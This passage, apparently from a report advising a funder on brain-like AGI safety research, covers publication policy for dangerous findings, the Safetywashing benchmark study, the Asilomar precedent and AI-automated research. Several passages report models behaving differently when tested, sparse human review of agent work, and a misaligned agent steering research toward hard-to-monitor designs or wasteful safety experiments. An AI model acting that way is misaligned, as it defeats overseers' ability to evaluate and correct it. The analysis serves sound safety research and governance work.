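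One proposal was that researchers show potentially dangerous findings to a few trusted people, and take harmless ones to a public forum, then to a preprint site and a conference. Most people at a machine-learning conference care more about capability than safety. But a small circle leaves out newcomers who might spot a mistake, and young academics need publications to get jobs. Another contributor argued that topic matters more than audience, because someone whose result is too dangerous to publish should usually have worked on something else. That is good advice for a foundation, which has much more control before it makes a grant than after the results are in.

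Conjecture, an AI safety company, wrote an internal policy for findings that could speed up AGI. The company assumed that some of its employees would come across such findings, because ideas for making AI more capable can arise during alignment work. Most of the field still publishes openly, though. For example, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) sets out a long research agenda for anyone to use, and its co-authors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities. The fact that open publication is common doesn't show that it is the right policy.

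Byrnes is stricter about his own field. In *“Endgame safety” for AGI* (2023), he describes conversations in which he refuses to tell other safety researchers how he thinks people will build AGI. He says his opinions are either wrong or dangerous to share. When they protest that the answer would help their safety research, he tells them to work on something else until somebody publishes it, or to plan for each possible answer. One reader replied that engineers can't solve a problem they aren't allowed to discuss freely.

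A simple calculation helps show when Byrnes is right. Suppose somebody will publish a key fact about the cortex in three years, and AGI will follow five years later. A researcher who already knows the fact could tell a colleague, who would use it to start on a safety idea now. If the fact stays secret, the colleague has eight years to work on the idea instead of five. If it leaks immediately, AGI arrives in five years instead of eight, so the colleague gains nothing and everyone else working on safety loses three years. If every year of safety work is equally valuable, telling the colleague does more good than harm only when the idea's share of all useful safety work is larger than the chance of a leak. With a 10% chance of a leak, the idea would have to account for more than a tenth of that work.

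Few ideas are that important, so it is usually better not to publish ideas about the learning algorithm. Facts about the hypothalamus are different because publishing them would speed up AGI much less. In many projects, researchers can also separate the two kinds of knowledge. For example, a team studying how small agents behave under different reward functions could publish the reward functions and the behaviour but leave out any trick that made the agents learn faster.

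### Whether a safety score only tracks ability

A funder also needs to know whether a project's reported progress on safety is real. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether common safety tests measure anything beyond general ability. If they don't, a developer can raise its safety scores by training a larger model and present this as safety research.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics and medicine. As a single capability score, they used the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how closely each safety ranking agreed with the capability ranking.

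For example, suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capability, and 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 on a safety test. The differences in rank are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and their squares add up to 4. The rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24), which is 0.8, or 80%. By comparison, mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of about 81.5%. Ren and colleagues count anything below 40% as low.

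| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats different groups alike when making decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists attempts to get round its safeguards | −31.4% |
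| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the tests tracked capability closely. A negative correlation means that more capable models did worse. Ren and colleagues also found that people's arguments about which tests would track capability were a poor guide to the results. They want designers of new safety tests to report each test's correlation with capability.

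Changing the formula can separate calibration from accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. The Brier score, a popular measure of calibration, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, while the root-mean-square calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%. Suppose one model always claims to be 90% sure and is right 90% of the time, and another always claims to be 60% sure and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so both have a calibration error of zero. But their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24, where lower is better, because the Brier score also penalises the second model's lower accuracy.

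As Ren and colleagues point out, a low correlation doesn't show that a test is good, since a test that gave random scores would have one too. Their method also can't detect spillover, because it measures whether more capable models score better on safety, not whether safety research makes models more capable. They left out interpretability, where the worry about spillover was strongest, because the field had no well-established tests.

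Safety tests have since become harder to trust for a different reason. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish models in normal use from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. A safety score can therefore be independent of ability and still give a funder very little information.

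The method could still help with brain-like AGI, even though none exists to test. Researchers could train small simulated agents with several reward functions and at several levels of ability, then measure how considerately each behaves when nobody could catch it cheating. A reward function that produced considerate agents at every level of ability would be worth studying further, but if only the most capable agents were considerate, researchers would learn little about the reward functions.

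### Who can change the direction of research

Byrnes complains that people say "we" will stop if AGI looks dangerous, although no such group exists. For companies to stop voluntarily, the people building AGI have to believe the argument that it is dangerous. Compelling them by law requires politicians to believe it too, and the builders still have to be convinced because nobody can enforce a law perfectly against secret laboratories.

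Byrnes sees Hawkins and LeCun as evidence that this will take a long time, since both have heard the arguments for danger and rejected them. Hawkins read *Human Compatible*, a book on the subject by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and was unimpressed. A reader objected that Byrnes was the one being dismissive. Hawkins has explained his own view at length, and a foundation shouldn't assume that whoever holds out longest is wrong. It should ask what each side expects to see in an experiment.

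Nielsen gives other reasons why people are hard to persuade. Any detailed description of how a superintelligence would kill everyone is something a human could think of, so it isn't a good example of what a superintelligence could do. People who work out a convincing scenario may also sensibly keep it to themselves. Evidence about particular designs, such as a small agent that learns to hide its misconduct, avoids part of this problem because researchers can share it without giving anyone a plan for a catastrophe.

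Commercial incentives push in the other direction, as the investment in Flourish shows. But Nielsen argues that a technology's commercial potential isn't fixed, because public opinion can make it expensive to develop. Governments can also slow a technology by using bottlenecks in its supply chain. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the most advanced chipmaking machines, and in 2018 the United States pressed it to restrict sales to China. That kind of pressure would work less well on brain-like AGI if Byrnes is right that it could run on something like a gaming graphics card.

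Public funders of neuroscience could more simply fund a programme on the circuits behind social behaviour. Academic laboratories depend on grants, so this would draw some scientists away from the cortex without forbidding anything. Researchers can also choose to study these circuits instead of the cortex, as Byrnes does. Neither approach would influence a private company that has already raised its money.

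Biologists once acted together to limit the risks of their research. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or inserting DNA from viruses that cause tumours in animals. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, in California. They agreed that some experiments should still wait, but that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the estimated risk, including using weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the recommendations into rules for the laboratories it funded. It relaxed them over the following years as the work went on without the feared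 harm.

Several things made this easier than a similar agreement on AGI would be. Few laboratories could do the experiments, many of the scientists knew one another, and the biotechnology industry barely existed. The letter listed particular experiments, so everyone knew what to put off. The pause lasted only about seven months, and researchers could make a dangerous experiment safer with better containment and weaker bacteria. One agency funded much of the work. The scientists who judged the risk wanted to continue the research, which helped them agree but is also a reason for some caution about their judgement.

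The 2026 proposals to slow AI came from competitors in an industry with very large revenues. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match that commitment, the news agency ANI reported. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat. President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported, and on 29 September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors.

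At Asilomar, the scientists agreed on which research to postpone, and then their main funder made rules. AI companies have agreed that someone should monitor them, which is useful, but they haven't agreed on which research to delay, and the US government has resisted binding limits. Outside evaluators at the largest companies might also miss brain-like AGI. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that turning a design that seems irrelevant into superintelligence might take only 0 to 30 person-years of research. Ten people could do 30 person-years of work in three years, at a company too small for anyone to monitor.

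Academic neuroscience resembles the biology of 1974 more than the AI industry does, because public agencies fund much of it and its experiments fall into recognisable kinds. A meeting of neuroscientists could plausibly agree on which data about learning in the cortex to share less freely. The meeting would probably work only if it happened before companies had hired most of the people needed there.

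### Whether there is time

Nobody knows how long it will take to find out whether brain-like AGI can be safe. Some people therefore want to reach advanced AI sooner, so that safety researchers have real systems to study. *What are your thoughts on the argument that advancing capabilities could help make us safer?* describes a version of this argument, in which progress is likely to be slower now than later, when we will have more powerful computers and understand the brain better, so starting now would leave more time between the early systems and the dangerous ones.

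Byrnes answers that this depends on guessing which obstacle will be overcome last. People who hold this view think better neuroscience would help make later progress dangerously fast. But the same argument could equally support improving neuroscience now, so that the final stage starts sooner. Byrnes also thinks existing computers are more than powerful enough and only the right algorithm is missing.

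He also expects safety researchers to be short of time in the last stage before AGI. A less careful competitor will be close behind, and a company can't finish a ten-year line of thought in one year by hiring ten times as many people. If the researchers' tests show that the whole design is wrong, they won't have time to start over with a new one.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper, considers only the interests of people alive today. It compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will eventually die without it. On those terms, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting, and the best plan is often to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept much less risk. The plan also depends on people being able to stop at the right moment,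 and on Byrnes's estimate of 0 to 30 person-years, they might have almost no time to do so.

AI systems might do the safety research faster than people can. They already do much of the routine work of AI development. Pistillo and colleagues report that as of November 2026 Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its systems, and that OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of AI effort for each human workday. In one Anthropic project, AI agents designed every experiment, and people did little except set the direction. But choosing a good direction is the hard part of a question like whether an unbuilt AGI would care about people.

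The same agents can also speed up the research that leads to AGI. The part of a project that AI can't speed up limits how much faster the whole project can go. If AI makes a share f of the work s times faster, the whole project goes 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s) times as fast. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an evaluation of brain-like AGI would take ten years without AI, and that brain-like AGI would arrive in 15. If AI makes 40% of the evaluation work ten times faster, and the rest is animal experiments, arguments and persuasion, the evaluation takes 6.4 years. The work leading to AGI is mostly done on computers, so suppose AI makes 90% of it ten times faster. AGI then arrives in less than three years, and the evaluation is finished about three and a half years after that instead of five years before AGI arrives.

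How much AI can speed up brain-like AGI depends on how people build it. Copying the cortex would require waiting for mice to grow and microscopes to scan, as some of the safety work does, but reinventing its algorithm on computers would not. A foundation that wants AI to help with the safety work should therefore fund its slow parts now, such as recordings from the hypothalamus, so that the data are ready when AI systems are good enough to interpret them.

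One reader of Byrnes's post argued that starting the automated stage early could help, because careful companies might then control more of it. If three companies had the best AI and one of them cared mostly about safety, perhaps a third of the automated research would go to safety. Two years later, with more competitors, it might be an eighth. The reader said this assumed, among other things, that AI systems could have the important ideas and that people could trust them. Another reader doubted that AI systems could have those ideas, because alignment seemed to depend more on insights that build on one another than on computing power.

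Trusting AI agents is already a problem because people check very little of their work. Anthropic's monitoring programs flag about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and people look at about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people review about one in a million of all the records, or fewer. Human checks also slow the work down: Anthropic has found that its AI agents spend about 80% of their sessions waiting for people. This gives a company in a hurry a reason to remove the checks. According to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), the safety policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon already addressed the risks of AI that improves AI by itself.

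Pistillo and colleagues warn that a misaligned agent with control over research priorities could choose designs that people find hard to monitor, or approve safety experiments that waste time. Such an agent would decide which kind of AGI to speed up. Pistillo and colleagues want a US government task force to set a standard for what companies must report about the decisions they hand to AI. The standard could usefully also require companies to report when an agent proposes moving to a new type of design.

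### Acting before the answer is complete

A foundation will probably have to decide before the evaluation is finished. The foundation in the earlier example, which starts out 60% confident that brain-like AGI is safer, can act now on the 70%-accurate evaluation, worth 1.32 points, or wait three years for one that is 90% accurate. The later evaluation would be worth 2.84 points if the decision were still open by then. If there is a 20% chance each year that somebody else settles the matter, there is about a 51% chance that the decision will still be open after three years, and waiting is worth 1.45. If the yearly chance is 25%, waiting is worth only 1.20, so the foundation should use the early evaluation.

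A foundation can make a delayed grant next year but can't take back a published algorithm, so it should require more evidence for speeding up research than for waiting. Some of that evidence should come from people who neither share Byrnes's theory nor work for the company involved.

| Decision | When it makes sense | Signs that it was a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up a brain-like design | Independent critics have tried and failed to find a loophole in its reward function, small agents behave well in unfamiliar situations, and LLM-based AGI looks more dangerous | Developers keep the learning algorithm but change the reward function, or agents behave worse as they become more capable |
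| Hold back | The project would mainly reveal how the cortex learns, and nobody has a reward function that would make the result safe | Another laboratory publishes the same finding within months, or an important safety question turns out to depend on it |
| Hedge with work that helps either way | Reviewers disagree widely, and better evidence is years away | Companies use the results much more than safety researchers do |

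On present evidence, no brain-like design meets the conditions in the first row. The second row covers most work on the cortex's learning algorithm, and the third covers research on social drives, as long as somebody checks what else that research speeds up.

A foundation can easily look for some of the signs. It can check who cites its results, as people did when they traced two capability papers to the work on induction heads, and where its former grantees go to work. It can also keep a list of the projects it refused. If other laboratories regularly publish the same findings six months later, its refusals delay the work by only six months, and it should compare that delay with the medical benefits it gave up. If nobody does the work for years, its refusals matter a great deal, and so would a mistaken grant.
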